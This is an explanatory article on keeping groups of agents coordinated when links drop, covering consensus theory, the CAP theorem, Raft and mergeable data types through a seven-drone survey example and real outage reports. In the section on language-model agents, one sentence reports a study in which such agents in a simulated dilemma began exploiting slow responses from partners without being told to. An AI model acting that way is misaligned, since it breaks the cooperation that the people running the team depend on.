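# Coordinating groups of AI agents safely when communication is intermittent

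## What does intermittent communication do to a group of agents?

Coordinating a group of agents means getting them to work on a shared task without colliding, repeating each other's work or following contradictory plans. An agent here is a robot, program or language model that observes, exchanges messages and acts on its own decisions. Examples of such groups are database servers spread over several data centres, drones mapping a forest and, more recently, large language models that can use tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Each agent sees only part of the situation and depends on messages for the rest. Communication is intermittent when the links between agents come and go, so that a message may arrive late, be lost or have to wait until the next contact.

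Researchers in distributed computing, the study of programs that run on many connected machines, have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Roboticists met it when they began to send out robots in teams. In *Beyond Robustness*, a survey of resilient robot teams, Prorok, Malencia and colleagues (2021) point out that a team covers an area faster as more robots join, if they coordinate their motion, but warn that one robot's failure can cascade and undermine the whole team.

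### Seven agents survey a valley

Seven drones, agents 1 to 7, survey a flooded valley that their operator has divided into cells on a map. An agent flies to a cell, measures the water depth and tells the others that the cell is done. When agents 5, 6 and 7 work behind a ridge that runs across the valley, they can reach each other by radio but not the other four. A defect or an intruder may have compromised up to two of the seven. The example doesn't specify whether a conventional program or a language model makes the agents' decisions.

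When communication is intermittent, agents may repeat each other's work. If one agent's report that it has surveyed a cell is lost, a teammate may survey the same cell again. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, measured this kind of waste in simulations of four robots that had to visit ten targets. A robot crossed a target off its list only after visiting it or receiving a report that a teammate had. The study compared six methods of dividing the work under 24 settings of message loss. When the aim was to keep the team's total travel low, the best method averaged 1.15 repeat visits per mission and the worst averaged 3.41. The simulation never dropped the messages that prevent collisions, so these figures measure wasted travel but not crashes.

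The operator orders agent 6 to descend for a closer look at one cell, then withdraws the order because a rescue helicopter is approaching. By then agent 6 is behind the ridge and doesn't receive the withdrawal, so it descends. Agent 6 correctly followed a genuine order, but it acted on stale information, meaning information that was true when the operator sent it but no longer true when the agent used it.

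A program can make this mistake even when it checks for it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how a stale check set off about fourteen and a half hours of disruption at Amazon's cloud-computing business in October 2025. Several copies of a program install plans that tell other computers which addresses to use for a database service. Each copy checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force. One copy ran unusually slowly. Before it finished, another copy installed a much newer plan, which the slow copy then overwrote with its old one. A clean-up routine deleted the old plan as outdated, which removed every address for the service in the affected region, and engineers had to repair the damage by hand.

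Agent 7 reports dry ground where the water is two metres deep. Better radio would only spread the false reading faster. But the ridge makes the error harder to catch, because the four agents on the far side cannot send anyone to look.

### Links, delays and partitions

The communication graph represents the agents as points and draws a link between any two that can exchange messages at a given moment. It changes as they move. *CoCoPlan* (2026), a planning method for robot teams, gives a simple rule for when a link between agents *i* and *j* exists. Signal quality at time *t* is

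Q(t) = P − PL(d(t)) − α·d_obs(t),

where P is the transmission power, PL is the loss over the distance d between the two agents (it grows with the logarithm of d), and the last term subtracts a further amount for obstacles in the way. The link exists while Q exceeds a fixed threshold. In the valley, the ridge enlarges the last term, so agents 4 and 5 can lose their link at a distance that would be harmless over open water. An agent hovering above the crest could relay messages between the two sides. Once it leaves, the graph falls into parts that cannot reach each other, which is a partition.

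Messages may arrive late or be lost entirely. *Bringing Network Coding into Multi-Robot Systems* (Zaher, Solovey and Cohen, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which lateness does harm. First, an urgent message is useful only before some deadline, so the warning about the helicopter is worthless once agent 6 has descended. Second, the content of a message may no longer be fresh, and an old position report may mislead its receiver whenever it arrives. The usual remedy for loss, resending the missing packet, can worsen both problems. Protocols that deliver packets strictly in order hold back newer ones until the missing one arrives.

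While it lasts, a partition, which leaves the communication graph disconnected, is worse than delay or message loss. In *HECTOR* (2026), a system for supervising fleets of robots, delay and loss slow the flow of information and cause temporary inconsistencies, but a partition stops coordination messages altogether. If the graph is connected often enough, the robots correct missed updates once contact resumes.

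That optimism works for a list of finished cells, because a cell that two agents have surveyed is still surveyed. It works less well for contradictory decisions. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes how the software-hosting company's main data centre, on the US East Coast, was cut off for 43 seconds during maintenance. The software that chooses which database servers accept changes gathered a quorum (enough members that any two such groups share one) elsewhere and gave that role to servers on the West Coast. The East Coast servers had already accepted a few seconds of changes that the West Coast servers lacked, including 954 in one busy group of databases. The West Coast servers then accepted nearly 40 minutes of new changes. Because each side now held data that the other lacked, GitHub could not safely switch back. Service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

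### Crashes and lies

A crash fault is a failure in which an agent stops, as when agent 3's battery runs out and it lands in a tree. Some theoretical models assume that a crashed agent never comes back, while others allow it to restart and rejoin, as a drone might after a reboot. Robots can also fail partially. *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (2025) lists sensor outages and communication delays among temporary failures, and broken actuators, empty batteries and the loss of a whole robot among permanent ones.

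Agent 7 is still running, but it is Byzantine, meaning that through malfunction or compromise it may behave in any way at all, including lying. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals camped around an enemy city try to agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. The most troublesome thing a traitor can do is send different messages to different generals. Agent 7 could report dry ground to agent 5 and deep water to agent 6, and each would then pass on, in good faith, a report that contradicts the other's. The definition ignores motive, so a drone with a damaged sensor counts as Byzantine just as a hijacked one does.

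### What silence means

Agent 1 has heard nothing from agent 6 for a minute. Agent 6 may have crashed or be running slowly, or a ridge may be blocking its signal. The silence is the same in all three cases, so any rule that agent 1 applies to the messages it has received must produce the same decision.

Silence would be informative if the group could rely on the timing of its messages. *Quality of Service of an Asynchronous Crash-Recovery Leader Election Algorithm* (2017) draws the standard distinction between synchronous systems, which have hard limits on how long messages and computations take, and asynchronous systems, which have none. If every message arrived within two seconds and none got lost, an agent whose scheduled message was more than two seconds late must have failed. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, observe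 that without such limits or any other way to detect a death, no process can tell whether another has died or is just running very slowly. They assumed that the network eventually delivers every message, but the survey agents don't have that guarantee.

Practical systems therefore guess which agents have failed. Usually each agent sends a regular "heartbeat" message, and a component called a failure detector reports any agent whose heartbeat is overdue. The textbook *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) treats this report as a hint and uses the word "suspect" for it. The designer has to choose how long to wait for a heartbeat. In simulations for *MoRoCo* (2025), a framework for robot teams with restricted communication, a robot failed 356 seconds into a mission, and its team detected the failure only after a waiting limit of 30 seconds. Another team in the same test waited 60 seconds.

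A shorter timeout detects failed agents sooner but also marks more working agents as failed. During the Amazon disruption, health-checking software marked working servers as failed because their network settings had not yet spread through the system. It removed the servers from service and restored them when the next check succeeded. This work overloaded the software, which delayed the checks and led to the removal of still more capacity. Engineers eventually turned off automatic removal. Giving up on a silent robot can be just as mistaken. *ACHORD* (2022), which presents a system for robots with intermittent connectivity, includes a case in which a robot got stuck out of radio range with data that nobody else had. Another robot, acting as a relay, recovered the data.

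### Safety and liveness

How agent 1 should respond to the silence depends on which mistake would harm the group less. Distributed computing describes this choice in terms of safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as two agents occupying the same cell at once. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as every cell being surveyed by some agent. The distinction goes back to a 1977 paper by Leslie Lamport. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made it exact by treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If a run violates a safety property, it does so within some finite opening stretch, and no continuation can undo the violation. Any finite opening stretch can still be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property. They proved that every property of such runs is the conjunction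 of a safety property and a liveness property.

If agent 1 takes over agent 6's cell while agent 6 is still working but slow, the two may collide there, and the collision can't be undone. If agent 1 waits and agent 6 has failed, the cell goes unsurveyed, but an agent could still survey it later. A group that does nothing satisfies every safety property of this sort but achieves nothing. Most designs for intermittent communication give up some progress during a partition to avoid the irreversible mistake, and they differ in how much they give up.

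### Servers, robots and language-model agents

Most proofs about groups that communicate intermittently concern servers, and many of the field tests concern robots. The same words describe rather different events for servers, robots and AI agents.

| | Servers | Robots | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message | A packet in a fixed format | A radio packet with a position, plan or measurement | Text that enters the receiver's next prompt |
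| What breaks the link | Equipment failure, congestion | Distance, obstacles, interference | Network failure, but also lost context or separate sessions |
| What a fault looks like | A crash, an outdated copy, corrupted data | A dead battery, a jammed motor, a bad sensor | A fluent but wrong answer, a stalled task |
| What a wrong action costs | Outages and conflicting records | Wasted energy, damage, injury | Overwritten work, or whatever harm its tools can do |

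GitHub could restore its databases from backups, but a robot often cannot undo a failure. Zaher and colleagues simulated a car that pulls out to overtake a truck and must be warned of an oncoming vehicle in time to abort. The warning arrived in time in about 60% of runs with ordinary retransmission and about 80% with network coding, which sends redundant mixtures of packets so that the receiver can rebuild missing ones.

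Language-model agents can lose contact even when the network is working. According to *Token Coherence* (2026), a controlling program commonly pastes the full text of a changed document into the next prompt of every agent that might need it. An agent then knows the document only as long as that text stays in its context, the text that the model can take in at once. When something cuts the context short, the agent may go back to an earlier version of the work, which happened in 2.8% of the 1,642 recorded runs that *Token Coherence* cites from earlier research. Two sessions of the same agent can also fail to share information. In a test described in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026), an agent took part in an experiment through one message channel, but its session on the chat service Telegram had no record of it.

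Delay causes some of the same problems for these agents as it does for servers, and at least one that servers don't have. *SyncPlan* (2026), a method for directing several agents in games, addresses the problem of agents carrying out stale actions, as agent 6 did, when replanning is late. Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, found that language-model agents in a simulated dilemma began to exploit slow responses as delay grew, without being told to.

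### How far the comparison holds

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that teams of language models share four properties with networks of computers. The agents are independent, in that each works from its own local context and sees only part of what the team is doing, just as a server has its own memory and no view of the whole system. They communicate through messages because they do not share their state directly. They work concurrently, so they can use stale information or silently overwrite each other's files, as happened in the researchers' coding experiments. They are also fallible, since a model can invent a fact or stall, much as a server can crash or return corrupted results.

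The same researchers name two mismatches. Servers exchange messages under formally specified protocols, while language-model agents write in natural language, which is ambiguous. If agent 2 reports that "the north side looks clear", agent 5 may conclude that the cells there are finished, or only that they are free of obstacles. Conventional error-checking can confirm that the sentence arrived intact, but not that agent 5 understood it as agent 2 meant it.

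The other mismatch is that traditional theory often assumes well-defined failures, whereas a language model's failures can be semantic (errors in the meaning of what it writes) and probabilistic. Agent 7 may misread a photograph and send a false report that is on time and correctly formatted, then read the same photograph correctly on a second attempt. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, add that meaning can drift over several rounds of messages without an obvious error at any single step. Such faults are easy to miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study that deliberately corrupted messages between agents in 29,000 runs, where 21% of the failures gave no immediate signal.

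Mieczkowski and colleagues think the mismatches make the comparison more useful, because the theory supplies a baseline for measuring departures. This is persuasive for stale information and overwritten work, since both result from local knowledge and late messages, however the agents make decisions. The argument is harder to apply to guarantees against Byzantine agents. A language model that gives a false report fits the definition, but the guarantees typically assume a limit on the number of faulty agents, here two of seven. That limit may not hold if every agent sometimes errs and all seven run the same model, because one misleading photograph could fool more than two of them at once.

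## What can no protocol guarantee when messages may be lost?

Lost messages limit what a group can do even when every agent is honest and works correctly. A protocol is a set of rules for what each agent sends and does, based on what it has observed and received. For several basic tasks, researchers have proved that no protocol succeeds in every case, however many messages the agents exchange. The proofs use situations that look identical to one agent but require different actions from it. A more intelligent agent would do no better, because it could not tell the situations apart from what it had observed or received.

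### Two generals

Agents 4 and 5, on opposite sides of the ridge, have to lift a sensor cable from opposite ends. If they lift together, the cable clears the ridge. If one lifts alone, the cable's weight drags that agent into the ground. This is a version of the two generals problem, also known as coordinated attack. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, credit the problem to Gray (1978). Two divisions of an army camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. They have no plan in advance, so if no message arrives, neither attacks.

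General A sends a messenger to tell General B to attack at dawn. A can't tell whether the messenger arrived, so A won't attack without an acknowledgement. B sends one but can't tell whether it arrived, and B knows that A won't attack without it. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A can't tell whether that message arrived either. The generals have this problem even if every messenger gets through.

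To prove that no other scheme works, suppose some protocol guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all, and sometimes leads them to attack. Of all the exchanges that end in an attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages. At least one message arrived, because the generals stay in camp if none do. Say the last one went from A to B. Now suppose that this message and any later ones are lost. A has received exactly what it received before, so A still attacks, and the protocol guarantees that B attacks too. This exchange ends in an attack with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts our choice of an exchange with the fewest, so the protocol can't exist.

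The argument assumes that the generals have no plan in advance. If agents 4 and 5 have accurate clocks, the operator can program a lifting time before take-off, and the agents need no messages. But then they can't safely call off the lift if agent 4 sees that the cable has snagged. The same proof applies with lifting and waiting swapped, so no exchange of messages lets both abandon the plan without a risk that one lifts alone.

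Agents can reduce the risk of failure by sending a message many times. Agent 4 could send the lifting time ten times and then lift regardless, while agent 5 lifts if it receives at least one copy. If each copy has a 30% chance of being lost, independently of the others, all ten are lost about six times in a million. Halpern and Moses accept that a protocol can make a joint attack very likely, under suitable assumptions about delivery. Independence is a doubtful assumption in the valley, because a ridge that blocks one copy will probably block all ten.

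### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explained the generals' failure by what each of them knows. On the definition they use most, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation compatible with what the agent has observed so far. Write E(φ) for "every agent in the group knows φ". Further levels follow by repetition:

E¹(φ) = E(φ), and Eᵏ⁺¹(φ) = E(Eᵏ(φ)).

At the second level, every agent knows that every agent knows φ. A fact is common knowledge when it is known at all of the infinitely many levels.

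A puzzle about muddy children shows why the levels matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's forehead. Both therefore know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice doesn't know that Bob knows this, because if her own forehead were clean, he would see no mud. Their father announces in front of both that at least one of them is muddy, then asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. Alice now reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have said yes. Bob reasons the same way, so when the father asks again, both say yes. The announcement repeated what each child already knew, but because they heard it together, each learned that the other knew it too. Telling each child secretly would not have helped them.

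A guaranteed joint attack requires every level of knowledge, whereas the puzzle with two muddy children requires only the second. Suppose a correct protocol leads both generals to attack. A also attacks in every situation that A can't distinguish from this one, and because the protocol is correct, B attacks in those situations too. A therefore knows that both are attacking, and by the same reasoning B knows it as well. Since this holds in every run where both attack, each general also knows that the other knows it, and the argument repeats for every further level.

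Each delivered message can add at most one level of knowledge about what other agents know. Halpern and Moses proved that where messages may fail to arrive, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages delivered. The programmed lifting time works because agents with a shared clock all know when it is five o'clock without exchanging messages, but a new order can't become common knowledge because it has to be sent. The result also holds if every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long.

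Even when every message arrives, slight uncertainty about timing prevents agents from attaining new common knowledge. Suppose a message arrives either immediately or after a delay ε, and neither agent can tell which. The sender must wait ε to be sure the receiver has the message, and each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε, so the agents never complete the infinite series of levels that common knowledge requires. Because every practical system has some such uncertainty, Halpern and Moses concluded that, strictly speaking, none can attain new common knowledge.

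Halpern and Moses thought this less damaging than it sounds, because only perfectly simultaneous action requires common knowledge. If a radio channel delivers every broadcast to all agents within a quarter of a second of one another, they can act within the same interval, and a cable with some slack will tolerate that. But this works only if delivery is guaranteed. Halpern and Moses proved that when messages may be lost for good, the generals can't even ensure that if one attacks, the other will eventually attack.

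### Agreement when one agent may crash

If the network delivers every message sooner or later, eventual coordination becomes possible again, as long as no agent fails. Suppose the seven agents must choose whether to map the north end (0) or the south end (1) of the valley next. Each starts with a preference, and they need consensus, meaning all correct agents decide on the same value. Each could send its preference to the other six, wait for theirs, and follow the majority. But if agent 3 may have crashed, the others could wait for it forever. If they stop waiting, some may have counted its vote while others have not.

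Fischer and colleagues proved that no deterministic protocol fully avoids this difficulty. They assumed that the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, that no agent lies, and that at most one crashes. But the network is asynchronous and may deliver messages in any order, and the agents have no synchronised clocks and cannot detect a crash. The agents are also deterministic, so the same state and the same incoming message always produce the same next step.

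The theorem covers any protocol that can decide either 0 or 1 but never decides both in the same run. Every such protocol has some run, with at most one crash, in which no agent ever decides.

The proof tracks the state of the whole group, which consists of every agent's memory and all messages still in transit. A state is undecided (the paper's term is "bivalent") if the group could still end with either 0 or 1. Otherwise it is settled for 0 or for 1.

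At least one starting state is undecided. If all were settled, some would be settled for 0 and others for 1. Changing one agent's preference at a time can turn a 0 state into a 1 state, so one of those changes, say to agent 3's preference, must switch the outcome from 0 to 1. If agent 3 crashes before it sends anything, the other six can't tell the states before and after that change apart, so they decide the same value in both. This contradicts the two states having different outcomes.

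From any undecided state, the network can also deliver any given waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the group undecided. Suppose this were false for a message m addressed to agent 3. Then delivering m would always settle the outcome, on 0 at some moments and on 1 at others. Two such moments would be separated by a single other delivery, so m would settle the outcome on 0 if it arrived just before that delivery and on 1 if it arrived just after.

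If the other delivery goes to agent 5, the group reaches the same state in either order, because neither agent has seen what the other received. That state can't be settled for both values. If the other delivery also goes to agent 3, only agent 3 can tell which came first. Suppose agent 3 falls silent before either message arrives. The remaining six must still reach a decision, since agent 3 may have crashed. But if it is only slow, it could resume and receive m first, which leads to a state settled for 0, or the other message first and then m, which leads to a state settled for 1. One of these outcomes contradicts the decision the six have already made.

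The group can therefore run forever without deciding. The agents take turns receiving their oldest waiting message, and before each turn the network delivers other messages in an order that keeps the group undecided. Every message arrives, and no agent crashes in this run. The protocol fails because it must allow for a crash, so it can't let the agents wait for an agent that is only slow.

Whether a protocol can guarantee a decision depends partly on when agents crash. In the same paper, Fischer and colleagues gave a protocol that always reaches a decision if a strict majority of the agents are running at the start and none of those stops later. Four working drones out of seven would be enough, even if none of them knew beforehand which three were dead.

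The theorem also doesn't show how often a protocol will stall, and a protocol runs forever only if messages keep arriving in an unlucky order. Fischer and colleagues wrote that their result didn't make such problems unsolvable in practice. They suggested more realistic assumptions about timing, or a weaker requirement, such as termination with probability 1. A later survey, *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, also lists failure detectors and stronger means of synchronisation as ways around the theorem.

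The protocol in Ben-Or's *Another Advantage of Free Choice* (1983) terminates with probability 1 by letting agents toss coins. The agents exchange votes in rounds, and an agent that sees no sufficiently clear result picks its next vote at random. An endless run is conceivable but has probability zero, because enough random votes eventually coincide to produce a decision. The guarantee holds as long as a majority of the agents keep running, even if an adversary who knows everything about the system controls the order in which messages arrive. A language-model agent that samples its words at random isn't deterministic either, so the impossibility theorem for deterministic agents doesn't strictly cover it. But random wording alone doesn't provide Ben-Or's guarantee, which depends on when the agents toss their coins and how they count the votes.

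### Progress once the network settles

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), kept the agents deterministic and made a modest assumption about timing instead. They assumed that message delay has a limit, but one the designer can't fully rely on. In one version, the limit always holds, but nobody knows what it is. In another, which fits the valley better, the designer knows the limit, but it holds only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilization time. Before then, messages may arrive late or not at all.

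A simple timeout is not enough, because if it is too short, the group may soon treat all its members as failed. Dwork and colleagues instead separated safety from liveness. Their protocols never let two correct agents decide differently, whatever the network does, but guarantee a decision only after the network has stabilized. The network then has to stay stable only until the agents have finished.

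Their protocol for crash faults needs at least 2t + 1 agents to tolerate t crashes, so seven agents can tolerate three. The agents take turns leading. Each agent tells the leader which values it could accept, and the leader proposes one that at least four of the seven could accept. An agent that receives the proposal locks the value, meaning it will accept no other for now, and sends an acknowledgement. When the leader has four acknowledgements, it decides on that value. Before the next turn, the agents compare locks, and an agent gives up its lock if it learns of a different value locked in the same turn or later.

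In a group of seven agents, once a leader has decided, at least four agents hold locks on its value. At most three could accept a different value, and a rival proposal needs four to accept it, so lost messages can delay the decision but can't produce a second, conflicting one. After the network settles, all correct agents decide within 4(N + 1) rounds of messages, where N is the number of agents, which is 32 rounds for seven agents.

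An agent can't safely stop communicating once it has decided, because others may still need its messages. Dwork and colleagues note that if messages may be lost before the network settles, any protocol that tolerates even one crash has some run in which a correct agent never stops taking part. Their approach has still been very influential in practice. The distributed-computing conference DISC (2007) credited the work with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems when it announced that their paper had won the Dijkstra Prize.

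### Answering during a partition

A protocol that stays safe by waiting may have to wait for as long as communication is blocked, and an agent may need an answer sooner. In *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), Gilbert and Lynch examined what happens when an answer can't wait. They proved a conjecture that the computer scientist Eric Brewer put forward in 2000, now known as the CAP theorem after consistency, availability and partition tolerance.

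Their theorem concerns a shared record that agents can read and write, such as the status of a cell on the survey map. The record is consistent if it behaves as though there were a single copy that handled one request at a time. A read that begins after a write has finished must therefore return the value written or a later one. The record is available if every request to a working agent eventually receives a response, even when that agent has lost contact with all the others. There is no limit on how long the response may take. Partition tolerance means that both properties must hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

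To prove this, suppose agents 1 to 4 are on one side of the ridge and agents 5 to 7 are on the other, and no message crosses. The map lists cell 12 as unsurveyed. Agent 2 surveys it and writes "surveyed". Availability requires this write to finish, even though the other side can't confirm it. Agent 6 then reads the status of cell 12, and availability requires an answer. Agent 6 has received the same messages it would have if agent 2 had written nothing, so it must answer "unsurveyed". The read began after the write had finished, so this answer violates consistency.

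Clocks confine the conflict to times when messages are lost, but don't remove it. Gilbert and Lynch describe a scheme in which one agent keeps the official copy. Any other agent sends its request there, waits for the longest possible round trip, and uses its own copy if no reply comes. The answers are consistent as long as every message arrives within the time limit. Without clocks, even this is impossible, because an agent can't distinguish a lost message from a slow one. Gilbert and Lynch also define a weaker form of consistency that permits stale answers during a partition but limits how long they can persist once messages get through again.

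A drone designer must choose whether to give up consistency or availability during a partition, because the terrain determines whether the radio works. People often summarise the theorem as "two out of three", and Gilbert and Lynch wrote that any two of the properties are achievable, but their example of a consistent and available system is one in which no partitions occur. The definitions are also strict, so if the four agents accept updates and the three refuse them, the system counts as unavailable even though it still serves most of its members.

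### Choices left to the seven agents

The operator can make different choices for different requests. Agent 6 may as well answer from its own copy of the map when asked whether cell 12 has been surveyed, since wrongly believing that it hasn't wastes a flight. But if agent 6 needs to know that no other agent is in cell 12, it should refuse to act until it has confirmation, because a mistake could cause a collision.

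Under the crash-tolerant protocol of Dwork and colleagues, the group of four is just large enough to form a quorum and continue making joint decisions, while the group of three has to wait. But the protocol tolerates at most three missing agents, and the split has already cut off three. If agent 2's battery runs out before contact returns, neither group can make a joint decision. The versions that protect against lies need at least 3t + 1 agents to tolerate t Byzantine agents, which is seven for two compromised drones, and a decision then needs the support of five. Neither group has five, so joint decisions stop until the ridge no longer separates the groups.

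If the operator withdraws an order to descend while agent 6 is behind a ridge, no protocol can guarantee that the withdrawal reaches it. But the operator can include an expiry time in the original order, which agent 6 can check against its own clock without receiving another message.

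## How can a divided group keep deciding and later reunite?

When the ridge splits the seven agents into groups of four and three, the team can let only a majority make joint decisions, which leaves the three waiting for some answers. Alternatively, both groups can make decisions and merge their records when they regain contact. A team can use majority rule for some decisions and merging for others, and researchers have found exact tests for which decisions are safe to merge.

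### Why two majorities can't disagree

In a group of seven agents, a majority is at least four. Any two majorities share at least one member, because two separate groups of four would need eight agents. Four agents are therefore a quorum. If every joint decision needs four approvals and no agent approves two conflicting decisions, two conflicting decisions can't both pass, because the shared member would have had to approve both.

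The overlap also carries information from one decision to the next. If agents 1 to 4 make a decision today and agents 4 to 7 make one tomorrow, agent 4 takes part in both and can tell the others what the team has already decided. But every decision must have a majority of all seven agents, including those out of reach. If agents 5, 6 and 7 were cut off and counted only themselves, two of them would look like a majority.

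*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) presents Raft, a protocol that relies on this overlap. Raft was designed to be easier to understand than Paxos, the starting point for most systems at the time, and 33 of 43 students scored higher on a quiz about Raft than on one about Paxos. Each agent keeps a log, a numbered list of commands such as "survey the south end next", and carries out the commands in order. If the agents are deterministic and their logs match, they all end up in the same state.

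### Electing a leader

Raft divides time into numbered terms. Each term begins with an election and has at most one leader, which adds new commands to the log and copies them to the others. The leader also sends regular heartbeats. An agent that hears nothing for a set time moves to the next term, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each agent votes for at most one candidate per term, so at most one candidate can collect four votes.

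If several agents stand for leader at once, they may split the vote and have to start again. Raft makes this rare by making each agent wait a random time before standing, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds. Ongaro and Ousterhout repeatedly crashed the leader of a group of five servers under conditions that encouraged split votes. Electing a new leader took more than ten seconds when all servers waited the same time. With five milliseconds of randomness, the median time without a leader was 287 milliseconds. Drones on slow radio links would need longer waits, because the wait should be about ten times as long as it takes to exchange messages with the whole group.

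### Copying the log across a split

Suppose agent 6 is the leader in term 3 and all seven logs are identical through entry 8 when the ridge cuts off agents 5, 6 and 7. Agent 6 adds "survey the north end next" as entry 9 and sends it out, but only agents 5 and 7 receive it. An entry is committed once its leader has stored it on a majority of the seven agents, and agents carry out only committed entries. Entry 9 is stored on only three, so no agent acts on it.

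On the other side of the ridge, agents 1 to 4 stop receiving heartbeats. Agent 2's waiting time runs out first, so it starts term 4 and wins the election with four votes. It adds "survey the south end next" as its own entry 9. All four agents store the entry and head south.

When contact returns, agent 6 receives a message from term 4 and stops acting as leader, because its own term is 3. Agent 2 sends its entry 9 with the number and term of the entry before it. Agent 6 has the same entry 8, so it replaces its own entry 9 with agent 2's. If entry 8 had differed too, agent 2 would have worked backwards to the last entry on which the logs agreed. No agent had acted on the discarded entry, so the team has nothing to undo.

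A later leader must not erase the decision to go south. Raft prevents this by having each agent refuse to vote for any candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. A log is more up to date than another if its last entry has a later term or, when the terms are equal, if it is longer. Four agents store the decision and a new leader needs four votes, so at least one voter has the decision in its log and will refuse a candidate whose log is behind its own. Ongaro and Ousterhout proved that every later leader therefore holds every committed entry.

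The proof also requires a new leader to treat an entry left uncommitted in an earlier term as committed only after it has committed an entry from its own term. Even if the leader has copied the old entry to a majority, a rival whose log ends in a later term could still win an election and overwrite it.

### What the three cut-off agents may do

Agents 5, 6 and 7 can still fly, take measurements and finish cells that committed entries had already assigned to them. They can answer questions from their own copy of the map if a stale answer is acceptable. They can also store proposals for later, but they can't commit any.

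If the old leader is with the four, the other three agents will keep starting elections they can't win, and each attempt raises their term number. When they rejoin, the higher number makes the working leader step down, and the team has to hold another election. If the four committed anything during the split, the returning agents can't win that election either, because their logs are out of date.

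The three also can't declare themselves a new team. In Raft, a membership change is a log entry that needs a majority of both the old group and the new one. The four can meet this condition and reduce the team to themselves. They would then need only three votes instead of four, so they could lose another agent and continue. But agents 5, 6 and 7 would have no vote until the four readmitted them.

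Raft's guarantees hold despite delays, lost messages and partitions, but not if agents lie. For example, a dishonest agent could vote for two candidates in the same term. A group that must tolerate this needs larger quorums.

### How GitHub ended up with two histories

A majority rule protects only the decisions that go through it. GitHub's outage of October 2018 followed a 43-second loss of contact. The software that put the West Coast servers in charge was built on Raft and worked as configured, but the East Coast databases had already accepted changes that the West Coast lacked. A majority had to agree on which servers accepted changes, but it didn't have to approve each change.

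GitHub decided to protect its users' data even if that meant a longer outage. Engineers paused some services, restored several terabytes from backups and waited for dozens of database copies to catch up. Meanwhile, some users saw data that was hours old. The backlog grew to more than five million notifications for other companies' software, and the system dropped about 200,000 of them because they had expired.

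GitHub lost no user data in the end, but both sides had accepted changes without a rule for combining them, so its engineers had to go through the changes recorded only on the East Coast. They could reconcile some automatically and had to contact users about others. Some users had already made the same change again.

### Records that merge by themselves

Programmers can choose such a rule in advance. A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) is a kind of record that agents can update separately and always merge into the same result. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) describes its state as only growing, in some fixed sense. Agents can merge copies in any order, and merging the same copy twice has no further effect. CRDTs therefore suit radio links that delay, reorder or repeat messages.

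Suppose the team counts its photographs and has taken ten when it splits. The four then take three more and the three take two more, so one side's total is 13 and the other's is 12. The correct total is 15, but neither the larger number nor the sum gives it. The usual solution is to keep a separate count for each agent:

- At the split: (2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1), total 10
- The four's copy: (3, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 1), total 13
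- The three's copy: (2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1), total 12
- Merged: (3, 1, 4, 1, 2, 3, 1), total 15

The merge takes the larger number in each position. This works because only agent 1 raises the first number, only agent 2 the second, and so on.

A set of surveyed cells is even simpler. If both sides start with {3, 8}, the four agents on one side add 12 and 15, and the three on the other add 12 and 20, the merged set is {3, 8, 12, 15, 20}. Cell 12 appears once, although two agents surveyed it.

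Removing an item takes more care. Agent 6 finds that its sensor was faulty when it measured cell 8 and deletes the cell from its side's set. The four agents on the other side still have it, so the merge would put it back. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe the common remedy of keeping removals in a second set that also only grows. A cell then counts as surveyed if it is in the first set but not in the second. In this simple form, no agent can restore cell 8 after surveying it again, so the team should list individual surveys instead of cells. The removals also pile up, and all the agents eventually have to agree on which to discard, though they can do this in the background.

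A merged record can be well defined and still be wrong for the task. Suppose the valley has one charging pad, which both sides can reach. While out of contact, agents 2 and 6 each add a reservation for three o'clock. After the merge, every copy of the record contains both reservations, so two drones are due to land on one pad. A rule that keeps only the reservation made later would leave just one, but if contact returns at five past three, the drones may already have collided.

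### Conclusions that later facts can't retract

The set of surveyed cells merges safely because new reports only add to what the agents already know. The CALM theorem, short for "consistency as logical monotonicity", makes this precise. A program P is monotonic if more input never removes anything from its output:

if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T).

The theorem states that a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Ameloot and colleagues proved it after a 2010 talk introduced it as a conjecture.

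Two of Hellerstein and Alvaro's examples show the difference. Database operations are deadlocked if each waits for the next in a circle, and once a machine has found such a circle, information from other machines can't change that finding. But a machine can't safely delete an object from its memory just because it finds no reference to it, since another machine may hold one. Even a machine that already has all the data must hear from the others to know that they have nothing to add.

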